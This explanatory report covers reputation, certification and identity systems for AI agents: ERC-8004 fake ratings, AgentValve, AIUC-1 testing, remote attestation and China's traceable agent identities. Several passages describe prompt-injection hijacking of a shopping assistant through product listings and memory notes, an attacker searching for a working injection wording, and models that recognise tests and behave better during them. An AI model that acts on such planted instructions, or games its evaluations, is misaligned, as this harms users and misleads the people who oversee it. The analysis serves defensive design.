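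The median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70 in total. That is 259 times the fee for one rating, although an attacker wouldn't necessarily gain the whole amount. The study doesn't establish whether manipulated scores have cost anyone money. This attack wouldn't work on a client that ignores the plain average, as the standard advises.

### How the study flagged reviewers

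Opening a blockchain account is free, but a new account needs some cryptocurrency to pay its first fee, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments backwards. If account A sent the first money to B, and B did the same for C, then both B and C lead back to A. They flagged reviewers as a possible coordinated campaign when the reviewers led back to the same account.

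Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. A cryptocurrency exchange could be the first funder of thousands of customers who have never met. The researchers excluded programs that send money automatically, but they don't describe doing the same for exchanges. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns and give no error rate. The 90.6% on Base is therefore the share of reviewers with a common funder, and an unknown number of them may be honest.

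The method can also miss false identities. In one of the clearest cases, an operator on Base used a program to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a rating of 100. All but one of the accounts then did nothing more. The main funding test would apparently have ignored these accounts because their money came from a program.

Other evidence from Base doesn't depend on funding. Reviewers there had rated 11,800 agents that had no linked file, and so no published description or service for a customer to use. Most of those ratings are unlikely to have come from satisfied clients.

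On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that network. The ratings were almost certainly automated, but they may not have been meant to praise anyone, since 73% of the scores were exactly 70. Among the 154 agents on BSC that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points.

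Ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate inflation. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points. Agents that offered a service were the most affected, and 81% of those with ratings had at least one from a flagged reviewer.

A single busy reviewer may also be harmless. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on launch day. One account wrote 65.8% of the ratings these agents received, mostly about whether they were online and could be trusted. Liu thinks the account was an automated monitoring service. Its ratings might be accurate, but a buyer can't learn from them whether an agent does good work.

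Fewer than 1% of ratings on Base included proof of payment, which might help separate real customers from false ones. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with proof, the same share as for ratings without it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claim of payment is worthless if nobody checks it. But in their appendix, 669 of the 770 ratings with proof contain a code that matches a real transaction, so at least 612 ratings were both flagged and linked to a real payment. Those reviewers could be genuine customers whom the study flagged wrongly, operators paying their own agents, or people who copied somebody else's code.

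### Making fake ratings cost more

For the next version of ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues recommend giving each label a fixed unit and range, and replacing the plain average with a median or a similar measure. They also suggest limiting each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

A limit per account achieves little when accounts are free, so the paper calls for the standard to include a default filter against false identities. The filter would group accounts by common funder or verified identity, limit the weight of each group, and bar accounts in an owner's group from rating that owner's agent. An attacker who knew this could evade the filter by funding each account from a different exchange. Honest customers who used the same exchange, meanwhile, would share one group's influence. The paper leaves testing against adaptive attackers to future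 work.

The researchers also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task that the register can verify. For a payment, the register would check whether the reviewer had paid the agent's registered account before rating it. This would end ratings that cost only the network fee. But an operator could pay their own agent from a second account and keep the money, so the cost of a fake rating might rise only by the transfer fee.

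Deposits would put more money at risk. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put up a deposit and lose it if somebody successfully disputes their rating. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer promoting a product called AgentBond proposes that the agent put up the deposit instead. If the agent fails at the job, the client receives the deposit as compensation, which a bad rating doesn't provide. Either kind of deposit needs somebody to judge disputes. AgentBond uses three reviewers who decide by majority, which only works if the same person doesn't control two of them.

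Tying ratings to payments also makes more of people's business public. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) warns that ERC-8004 already creates a permanent public record of which agents and clients have dealt with each other. The paper proposes credentials that would let an agent prove a fact, such as that a real person is behind it, without revealing who that person is.

### Limiting the payment instead of correcting the score

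A false reputation does less damage if it can't unlock a large payment. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) describes a system that replaces the public score with limited amounts of trust between particular agents.

Suppose a buyer's assistant trusts a book-search agent with up to $10, and the book-search agent trusts a translation agent with up to $8. The assistant has never dealt with the translation agent, but it can pay that agent up to $8 through this chain. If it pays $5, AgentValve reserves $5 of trust on both links so that no other payment can use it. What happens to the reserved trust then depends on the buyer's verdict.

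| Buyer's verdict | Trust left on the two links | New direct trust in the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $10 and $8 | $5 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | $10 and $8 | None |
| Bad | $5 and $3 | None |

Suppose a fraudster creates 10,000 false agents that all claim to trust each other with millions of dollars. An honest agent's payment can reach them only through a link from some honest agent to a false one. If these links total $20, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any one time, however many false agents there are.

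New agents get their first trust from "TrustRoots", a starting group the system assumes is honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of trust, so $20 of trust costs $20 whether the seller uses one identity or a thousand. This is a version of the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered as a remedy for replaceable names.

A fraudster could also pose as a buyer and give bad verdicts on good work, which would use up the trust between honest agents. To limit this, AgentValve caps the length of a chain and lets a buyer earn trust only by paying for services. With a maximum of six links, the fraudster can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for every dollar it pays them.

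Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a trust network of 1,055 participants, derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They added as many as 10,000 false identities in each of five parts of the network, and the amount at risk never rose above its original limit. Under two simpler rules, which counted positive ratings or summed their reported value, the amount rose in proportion to the number of false identities. The prototype's result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software does what its designers intended. Outperforming the two simpler rules was easy because they had no defence against false identities.

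A shortage of trust looks like the bigger problem in practice. The researchers tried 100 sample payments on the real network, and 44 were impossible because the existing links couldn't carry the money by any route. With chains of up to ten links, 50 of the 100 went through. All 100 succeeded on a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, but nobody knows whether a real market will become that well connected. Fees are another obstacle to very small purchases, since even the simplest payment costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum.

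The guarantee covers only the money at risk at one moment, and the total loss over time can be much larger. If a victim doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline, AgentValve treats the silence as a neutral verdict and frees the same trust for the next fraud. The hijacked assistant, for example, bought a $58 textbook when a $25 copy was available. A buyer who never learned of the cheaper copy might well report a good purchase, and the dishonest seller would gain trust.

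### Selling a good record and abandoning a bad one

An ERC-8004 identity keeps its ratings when its owner transfers it. Suppose the software firm's assistant earns 500 honest ratings, and the firm sells the identity to someone who connects it to a program that cheats customers. The transfer clears the old payment account from the record, but the 500 ratings stay. One developer objected in an earlier post in the *ERC-8004* thread that an agent may not behave the same way after someone buys it.

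Liu recorded 1,961 transfers in roughly the first two weeks, involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents. These were not necessarily sales. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities, each to a different account. This looks like ordinary distribution to users. Neither study reports a market in good reputations.

A careful client could check the public ledger for a transfer and ignore any ratings from before it. But the seller could instead hand over the account's secret key, or sell the company that owns the identity, and the ledger would still show the same owner.

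A bad record is permanent too, but it is tied to the agent's number. The owner can register the same agent again for a small fee and stop using the old number. A client who looks up the new number then finds none of the complaints.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, would combine an agent's records from several blockchains and add formal penalties. The penalties would remain even if the owner later disconnected the identity that earned them, but they wouldn't apply to a new identity that the owner had never linked.

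TAP would also give less weight to short records, which would make starting again less attractive. An agent would need 1,024 ratings for its score to count in full. At the median fee on Base, that many fake ratings would cost about $2.76, so this rule is weak unless something else keeps out fake reviewers.

Honest companies can lose a good history by accident. A developer in the Ethereum Magicians thread describes businesses that have a regulated custodian handle their agents' payments. The custodian signs both the payments and the ratings with its own key, so if a business changes custodian, its history stays with the old one. The developer suggests a signed certificate that would credit the custodian's actions to the business's agent.

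That certificate would work because the business wants to keep its history. Someone with a bad record has no reason to request one, and ERC-8004 can't make the connection without it, because owners need an account to register but don't have to give their name.

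## Certificates that say an agent meets a safety standard

A certificate comes from a named organisation that has examined the agent, so readers can at least decide whether to trust that organisation. Almost anyone can post a rating on an open register, and readers often can't tell who did. Chan and colleagues describe three functions of a certification system: making claims about an agent, letting others verify them, and revoking them. AIUC-1, a scheme that has operated since 2025, is more developed in the first than in the other two.

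### What AIUC-1 tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, wrote the AIUC-1 standard. In July 2026 it sent the current requirements and its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard has 51 requirements in force. Most require a company to have a policy or a safeguard, such as a limit on the data its agent can read. Six require outsiders to run tests at least every three months. The examples in the table are invented.

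| What outsiders test | What they might try on a shopping assistant |
|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Hiding instructions in a product listing |
| Harmful output, including deception | Seeing whether it lies to a seller to get a discount |
| Output outside the agent's purpose | Asking it for medical advice |
| Extra risks specific to the agent | Coaxing it to reveal the buyer's top price |
| Invented facts | Asking about a book that doesn't exist |
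| Use of tools | Getting it to spend more than its limit |

The company must record the results and any fixes, but the requirements set no maximum failure rate, so two certified agents may have performed quite differently.

AIUC-1 mainly protects the businesses that buy agents. For example, it requires a certified company to have a plan for harmful output that causes "significant customer harm". The seller who lost money because the shopping assistant lied about a counterfeit report is not the software firm's customer. A tester could still check whether the agent lies to sellers, but only if someone thought to include that test.

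Several measures that would help an investigator are optional, including a cryptographically verifiable identity for each agent, logs that reveal tampering, and records of the tasks an agent passes to sub-agents. A certified agent could therefore still be hard to trace.

### Who tests and who decides

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to carry out the audits. AIUC helps the company seeking certification find and fix gaps, then tests the agent. An outside auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate.

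The auditors now include BSI, the British standards organisation (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the accounting firm Sensiba, which says it gained full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026). According to Sensiba, auditors examine the code, configuration and logs that the audited company actually uses, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts.

Recraft (2025) announced that it was the first AI image generator to earn the certificate. BlackLine, which sells financial software, announced its own certification in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Neither product is a personal shopping assistant.

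AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, roles that other schemes keep separate. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The company seeking a certificate also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

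AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified dangerous agents. This gives them an incentive to be careful, but only about losses AIUC insures. If a policy doesn't cover the cheated seller, or the seller never makes a claim, AIUC loses nothing.

The AICPA, the American accountants' organisation that governs a widely used audit of software companies, may provide some of the missing authority. In October 2026 it partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

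### From a test to a decision

Suppose a marketplace wants to admit only certified negotiating agents. Five steps connect the test to that decision.

1. The software firm defines the system: the model version, standing instructions, tools, memory and permissions.
2. Testers examine that system.
3. The certifier signs a statement of what it tested, against which standard, when, and until what date the result holds.
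4. The marketplace checks the signature and the date, asks whether the certifier has revoked the certificate, and confirms that it belongs to the agent making the offer.
5. The certificate expires, or the certifier revokes it early.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. A buyer who reads only that "the agent" passed can't tell whether the audit covered the version being sold.

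In the fourth step, certified companies can display a trustmark in the STAR Registry, a public list of technology suppliers and their security credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, added this option in July (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). Managers can look up a supplier there before signing a contract.

The marketplace has a harder task, because the trustmark belongs to the company's entry and the offer comes from one running agent. The company may have certified only one of several agents. An agent ID could carry the certificate, but the marketplace would still need proof that both belong to the software sending the message.

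AIUC-1 involves quarterly tests and a yearly review of the company's controls, according to Lagonsin. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

AIUC's submission and the attached requirements contain no rule on withdrawing a certificate. They don't specify how many failed tests would be too many, or whether a serious incident would lead to suspension.

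Revocation is also technically difficult because a certificate's digital signature remains mathematically valid after the certifier revokes it. A marketplace that checks only the signature and expiry date could keep accepting a revoked certificate until it expires, which could take most of a year if the certificate runs until the next annual audit. The marketplace could ask the certifier for the current status each time, but the certifier would then learn whom the marketplace deals with. Certificates that last one day would limit the delay to a day without revealing this, but the certifier would have to reissue them every day.

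### How a genuine certificate goes out of date

A genuine, unexpired certificate can still be wrong about the agent a marketplace is dealing with, because a company can change an agent in minutes.

| What changes | Example | What the old test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model with a newer version | How the new model responds to any of the tests |
| Prompt | The firm adds "never accept the first price" | Whether the assistant now lies to get a discount |
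| Tool | The assistant gains the ability to cancel orders | Whether an attacker can make it cancel them |
| Memory | The assistant saves a dishonest seller's note as a shopping rule | Whether that copy's later purchases are safe |

AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should reassess an agent after changes like these. It suggested retesting only the affected parts if the bank can show that the rest is unaffected. This is practical for a new tool with narrow powers but harder for a new model, because almost everything the agent does depends on the model.

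This advice was about banks, and AIUC-1 does not require it. The standard requires a certified company to decide which changes need approval, put someone in charge of each, and test them internally before release. One example it gives of a change that needs approval is a 10% shift in the agent's test performance. A company could therefore replace the model the day after a quarterly test, approve the change itself, and keep using the certificate for almost three months before outsiders tested the new version.

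The certificate could include a fingerprint of the model, the prompt and the list of tools, so that any change to them would produce a mismatch. This approach doesn't work for memory, because memory changes with every task and differs in each customer's copy of the agent. A certifier could test the rules for what an agent may save, but it couldn't test every memory that might result.

### Remote attestation

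A fingerprint is useful only if the marketplace can trust the computer that reports it. With remote attestation, a chip in the shopping assistant's server would report the fingerprint.

1. When the assistant's program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code, known as a measurement.
2. The marketplace sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a private key that the server's owner can't normally read.
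4. The marketplace uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature, then compares the measurement with the one in the safety certificate.

The random number stops the server from replaying an old answer. The signed statement can also include a new public key, while the matching private key stays inside the protected part of the server. The assistant can then sign its offers with that private key, so the marketplace can tell that they come from the software it just checked.

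This could supply the missing link between a certificate and a running agent. The certifier would vouch that software with a certain measurement passed the tests, and the chip would confirm that the server is running that software. AIUC-1 does not require anything like this. It lists checks for model tampering as optional, apparently for the company's own use.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether the software behaves well. The chip will also sign the measurement of a program written to deceive sellers.

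Attestation does not reveal a hijacking either, because the hidden instructions in a product listing reach the assistant as text after the program has started and do not change the measurement. If the assistant calls a model on another company's servers, the software firm's chip measures only the firm's own program, and the model provider would need to attest to the model separately. The method also depends on the chip keeping its key secret from an owner who can open the machine.

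### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the assistant passes 3,000 tests without a single failure. Let *p* be its true chance of failing a test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But a rate just below 0.1% is still compatible with that result and would mean nearly 1,000 failures over a million similar transactions.

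| Independent tests, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The firm can't restore the original limit by fixing the fault and repeating the failed test, because the repaired assistant is a changed system and would need another 3,000 clean results.

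Four quarterly rounds of 3,000 clean tests would lower the limit to about 0.025%, but only if the assistant stayed the same all year.

Thousands of prompts may also contain far fewer independent tests. Suppose the testers write 100 attacks and have software write 30 versions of each. If the versions of an attack always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 prompts amount to only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

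The calculation also assumes that real transactions resemble the tests, but an attacker will try to make them differ. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the assistant ignore its buyer's instructions. A tester who tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tries 30,000 on their own copy of the assistant has a 95% chance of finding at least one. They can then put that wording in every listing they post. If it works reliably, the assistant will fail in nearly every purchase that involves one of those listings, whatever its failure rate in the tests.

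Some AI models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. If the assistant recognised half of the 3,000 tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 1,500 would count as evidence, and the limit would double to 0.2%. If it recognised all of them, a clean result would not be evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Sigman says AIUC evaluates agents as they perform in production, which may make the tests harder to recognise.

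### Checking an agent while it runs

A test completed last month can't show whether someone hijacked the agent this morning. Before sending it sensitive information, a counterparty might want a fresh certificate that the agent's recent history contains no hostile instructions.

A person or program has to read that history to issue the certificate. Chan and colleagues point out that this reduces privacy, and they call finding methods to protect it an open problem. The shopping assistant's history might include the buyer's address, budget and reasons for wanting a book about a particular illness. The inspector can't skip these parts, because an attacker could hide an instruction anywhere.

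As with the detector for abusive accounts, false alarms would far outnumber real catches. Suppose attackers have hijacked 1,000 of a million agents, and a check catches 95% of those while wrongly rejecting 1% of the healthy ones. Among the agents that pass, the risk of hijacking falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. But the inspector must read a million histories and turn away nearly 10,000 healthy agents along with 950 hijacked ones. That may be worthwhile before a transfer of medical records, which nobody can undo. For a $25 textbook, a spending cap and a refund are cheaper and expose less information. The check would also be less effective if attackers could practise against it.

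A runtime certificate would also have to expire quickly, because the next web page the agent reads could hijack it. An expiry time of a few minutes would help, but requiring a new check whenever the agent reads something from an untrusted source would be safer.

The model provider could do the inspection, since it already receives the text of each call. No new company would then see the buyer's history, though the provider might be reluctant to report a weakness in its own model. If an agent used several providers, as MJ Rathbun did, each provider would need to check the calls it received.

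Remote attestation might reduce the loss of privacy. An inspection program could read the history inside protected hardware and release only a signed "pass" or "fail". The buyer could check beforehand that the server was running a program built to release nothing else. This would keep the history from the inspector's staff, but it wouldn't make the program better at spotting an attack.

Chan and colleagues also suggest using such inspections after an incident. If a buyer wanted to undo the purchase of the $58 textbook, an auditor could certify that hidden instructions had hijacked the assistant. The auditor would need to read only the history of that purchase, and the buyer would have a reason to allow it.

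### Do certified agents cause fewer incidents?

In the documents discussed here, AIUC, its auditors and the certified vendors give no figures comparing incidents among certified and uncertified agents, so there is no evidence here that an AIUC-1 certificate reduces harm. AIUC cautions that certification does not guarantee safety. Still, the testing may well lead companies to fix faults they would otherwise have missed.

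TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified websites' privacy practices, and its record is a reason for caution about certifying agents. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research by Edelman, which found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This is an example of adverse selection, because sites that visitors have reason to distrust have the most to gain from a certificate. Later research found that TRUSTe often hadn't made the checks it claimed to make.

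AIUC-1 should be harder for a dishonest company to obtain, since it involves an outside audit and repeated tests of the agent. But careful companies may be more willing to apply, in which case certified agents would have fewer incidents even if the certificate changed nothing. A fair study would need to compare similar agents, count incidents per transaction, and look for harm to outsiders as well as customers. AIUC may eventually have some of this data, because the companies it insures will report losses when they make claims.

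## China's plan for agents that are anonymous but traceable

A cheated seller can't use a safety certificate to find the person who ran the agent. Most schemes that do identify that person give a company either their name or an account linked to it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that would hide the name from every company an agent deals with but still let the police or a court find it.

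The paper's first author runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns part of the company that operates it. The other authors work for Chinese public bodies, two of which operate the system. Outsiders can't inspect the system, so the description below depends on the paper's account, although that account is unusually frank about the system's weaknesses.

### Who knows the person and who knows the agent

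The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, keeps records of the person behind an agent, while the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, keeps records of the agent itself. Only a reference number connects the two sets of records.

Suppose a buyer in China runs a shopping assistant on their own computer and decides to link it to their identity.

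1. The buyer opens the Center's app, which sends them to the ministry's online identity service. The service checks who they are, partly with a live face scan.
2. The service sends the Center a reference number and confirms that the buyer is a real person, but doesn't send the name. The number stays the same for this buyer at the Center. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same buyer.
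3. The buyer installs a connecting program from the Center. The assistant has its own pair of keys, and the Center records the public key under the buyer's reference number.
4. The Center issues a credential which shows that a verified person is behind the assistant. CNNIC, the body that runs China's .cn web addresses, gives the assistant a public address that looks like an email address.

The assistant can then prove to a marketplace that it is linked to a verified person, without revealing the person's name or the reference number. It makes a new proof for each call to a service that requires one.

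The buyer needs only one face scan, even to link more agents later. For a company, the identity check uses the national register of organisations instead.

### What is in force and what is on trial

The ministry's half of the system already operates for people. The Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the rules for the online identity service, took effect on 15 July 2025 and define it as a service for natural persons, meaning human beings. After public concern about a draft, the final rules made clear that enrolment is voluntary, according to Caixin (2025). In its first-anniversary statement, *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), the ministry reported that 40 million people had enrolled and that more than 530 apps and websites used the service.

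The official plans for agents are more tentative. Three government bodies issued guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines only call on the authorities to "explore" a registration platform with digital identities for agents, according to a translation by AppSec Adventures (2026).

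| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| In force | The ministry's voluntary identity service for people |
| Published as guidance | National standards for agent identity codes, and payment-industry guidelines |
| On trial | A separate agent-identity network with centres in Beijing and Xiamen |
| Under study | A national registration platform for agents |
| Built, according to its developers | The system that divides the record between the ministry and the Center |

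The first batch of agent identity codes numbered more than 2,000, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Ma (2026), in *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture*, reports that the standard behind them, now optional, is due to become mandatory. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) reports that China's state-backed payment association issued its own "know your agent" guidelines in August, under the central bank's guidance.

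The trial network belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Six applications joined it when the Xiamen centre opened in September, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). The first in real business use traces the origin of goods. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reported in October that the institute had since invited companies, universities and developers to apply. These reports describe registration and identity checks, but not a record divided between two agencies.

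The developers of the divided system planned to open it to the public between July and September 2026. They do not seem to have announced a launch, and the paper gives no figures on the system's use. In July, no Chinese law required anyone to link an agent.

### From a complaint to a name

Suppose the buyer's assistant cheats a seller by falsely reporting an item as counterfeit, as in the earlier examples, and the seller gives the police the assistant's address.

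The marketplace has kept the assistant's proof, so the police can confirm which agent made the call. They take a legal order to the Center, which gives them the buyer's reference number. They then take a second order to the ministry's identity service, which gives them the name for that number.

| Party | What it knew before | What it learns from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The message and the assistant's address | Nothing, unless the authorities release the name |
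| Marketplace | Which agent made the call, and when | That the police want the record |
| State Information Center | The assistant's key and address, the reference number, and the buyer's other agents | That the police are asking about this agent |
| Ministry's identity service | The buyer's name and reference number | That the police are asking about this number |
| Police | The complaint | The agent, the reference number and the name |

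Neither agency tells the buyer about the trace. The seller can't start one alone, and the police might not open a case over a few dollars. The plan allows this drawback because if victims could unmask an agent's owner themselves, so could companies that wanted to exploit the information.

The trace can also fail. A marketplace may accept agents without asking for proof, which leaves no record to follow. If it does ask, the proof shows that the assistant made a call but may not cover the exact words of its message. Sub-agents that share the assistant's connecting program also share its key, so the police can't tell which of them sent the lie.

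A fraudster could pay somebody else to pass the face scan and then link any number of agents to that person's name. Tracing the agents would identify the person who was paid, but the police would still have to find the fraudster.

The paper also claims that a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it. This can't be right as a general rule, because a fraudster could then escape responsibility by not linking the agent. Other evidence, such as a payment record or a match in a model provider's logs, might still lead to the operator.

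### If the record holders collude, leak or receive an order

Dividing the record between two agencies protects people well against a leak or a dishonest employee at one of them, but much less against the state, which controls both.

| Event | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy the Center's records | Agents grouped by owner, without names |
| Thieves copy the ministry's records | Names and reference numbers, without agents |
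| Thieves copy both | The owner of every linked agent |
| The two agencies secretly combine their records | The owner of every linked agent |
| An authority orders both to disclose one record | The owner of one agent |
| An authority orders both to disclose everything | The owner of every linked agent |

Thieves could breach the two agencies years apart and still match the stolen databases, because the reference numbers don't change. Suppose each database has a 2% chance of a breach every year, and the two risks are independent. Over ten years, a single database that held both names and agents would have an 18% chance of a breach, while the chance that thieves breach both separate databases is about 3%. The advantage of separate databases would be smaller if the agencies shared a supplier with poor security.

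The law is supposed to stop the agencies from combining their records and to block orders that cover thousands of people, but no technical barrier enforces either limit. Each agency may log its own part of a trace, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check the whole trace. An oversight body could do so if the law let it demand both logs, but it could then also connect names with agents.

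The separation looks even weaker when the police do the tracing. A draft law on cybercrime, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), puts the national public security authority in charge of fighting it. The same ministry already holds the names, so its investigators would need to obtain only the Center's record. The ministry and the Center also worked together on an earlier scheme for anonymous logins called RealDID, according to ForkLog's *China to roll out digital identification via blockchain platform*.

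Encryption could provide a stronger barrier. For example, five bodies could each hold part of a key, with any three needed to reveal a name, so two dishonest bodies could not reveal one on their own. The paper concedes that this would resist abuse better, but it would mean rebuilding the national identity service. The state would probably also appoint all five bodies.

The authors consider a divided record appropriate only where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and courts effectively limit tracing. Where courts don't, they advise "do not deploy escrow here". "Escrow" means that somebody holds the identity in reserve and releases it only under set conditions. The authors acknowledge that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, but decline to judge whether the country's courts restrain those authorities. Whether the system protects anybody from the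 state depends on whether the courts do.

A victim outside China has a further problem, because countries have no agreements to recognise each other's agent identities. The paper predicts that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that agents will trade mostly within separate blocs.

### Can monitoring and limits replace a name?

The argument for keeping some way to trace an agent to a name is that the alternatives don't compensate victims. As He and colleagues put it, somebody could watch an anonymous agent "in perfect detail and still have no defendant". Sellers can avoid an agent with a bad reputation, but that doesn't repay the sellers it has already harmed. Spending caps and other restrictions prevent some harm but never all of it, and the people harmed need someone to claim against.

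This is true for the cheated seller, almost by definition, because a lawsuit needs a defendant. But a name isn't enough by itself, since the person may have no money, may be standing in for somebody else, or may have broken no law.

The argument is much weaker for harms that nobody sues over. Suppose an agent tells small lies to 10,000 sellers and costs each $2. The owner gains up to $20,000, but no seller will go to court for $2. A buyer who pays $58 for a textbook without knowing about the $25 copy has no reason to complain. Volunteers who spend their evenings rejecting junk code from agents may have no legal claim.

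Limits and monitoring can help in all these cases. If a marketplace limited each agent to 50 messages a day, the agent would need 200 days to reach all the sellers, which would give staff time to notice the lies. But an owner who linked 20 agents could reach them all in ten days, and the marketplace couldn't see that the agents had the same owner.

The paper's claim covers only actions with legal consequences, and it accepts that other methods may matter more elsewhere. The police could also trace an agent without waiting for a lawsuit if they noticed a pattern of small frauds. But the paper warns that a power meant for serious crime could spread to minor offences and routine surveillance, and regularly tracing agents over $2 losses would be a step in that direction.

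### What an agent's errands reveal

Companies can still track a person's agent even if the person's name is hidden from them. Flanagan compares this to web browsing, where trackers and data brokers already infer a great deal from the pages people visit. Agents could reveal more, because their requests can include a person's goals, their constraints and the decisions they will leave to software.

Flanagan's examples are ordinary. People might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, to look for affordable housing, or to work out whether they can afford to retire.

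Suppose the buyer's assistant uses the same address everywhere. It asks a letting agency for a one-bedroom flat at a low rent, a pharmacy for a particular medicine, and a bookshop for a guide to divorce. Each company learns one thing, but if they match their records by that address, they can guess that the buyer is ill, short of money and leaving a marriage.

The bookshop also has a delivery address, which probably identifies the buyer. The companies would then have the buyer's name without asking the ministry or the Center. The Chinese proposal acknowledges that services can combine their records on an agent, and that the agent's errands may reveal who owns it.

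This can harm buyers who have done nothing wrong. An employer might learn of the illness, or a seller who knew that the buyer would pay up to $60 might raise a $25 price to $58. Flanagan is particularly concerned that the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could itself make such tracking possible.

### Separate identifiers and returning offenders

Selective disclosure is one technical response. It lets the assistant prove a single fact, such as that its user is over 18, while keeping everything else hidden. Each service learns less, but the services may still recognise the same agent.

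The European Union's digital identity wallet has this problem, according to He and colleagues, whose own system takes a rival approach. Each credential in the wallet carries a signature from its issuer that stays the same every time the user shows it, so an issuer that saw the signature again could connect the visit to the user. EU law forbids issuers to track people this way without their permission, but the current technology doesn't prevent it. The wallet also lets users disclose nothing and has no built-in way to trace a user who refuses to cooperate.

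Selective disclosure makes returning offenders harder to catch if it hides the details that services use to recognise them, such as a name or a payment card. A service could require proof that the user isn't banned instead, but somebody would have to keep the list of bans.

Another reply is to give each service a different identifier for the same person, as the ministry already does for organisations that use its identity service. The strictest version makes every visit look like the first. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI*, for example, treats the ability to link an agent's sessions as a leak of sensitive information.

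Both kinds of identifier make it harder to penalise repeated harm. For example, an offender who cheats one seller on each of 20 marketplaces could avoid a ban that requires two complaints.

| Identifier the marketplaces see | What they can connect | What happens to the offender |
|---|---|---|
| One for the person, used everywhere | Everything the person's agents do | A ban after two complaints, if the marketplaces share them |
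| One for each agent, used everywhere | Everything that agent does | The same, until the owner links a new agent |
| One for the person at each marketplace | The person's visits to that marketplace | No ban, because each marketplace has one complaint |
| A new one for every visit | Nothing | No ban, even after a second fraud on the same marketplace |

The Chinese design uses one address for each agent. Services can therefore track an honest buyer's assistant across the web, yet a banned offender can return with a new agent. The paper acknowledges that a marketplace can't ban the person behind an agent and that a person's agents can't build up a shared reputation.

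The Center could ban the person, since it knows which agents share a reference number. It can cancel all those agents' credentials without learning the person's name, and marketplaces that check for proof would reject the agents at their next call. At present, it may do this only when an authorised government agency formally asks. The plan leaves open which agencies qualify, whether a ban would cancel existing agents' credentials or only stop the person from linking new agents, and how the person could appeal.

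If marketplaces could report fraud directly to the Center, it would see all 20 complaints against one reference number. But it would also build a record of where each person's agents trade, and a few false complaints could shut an honest person out of every service at once.

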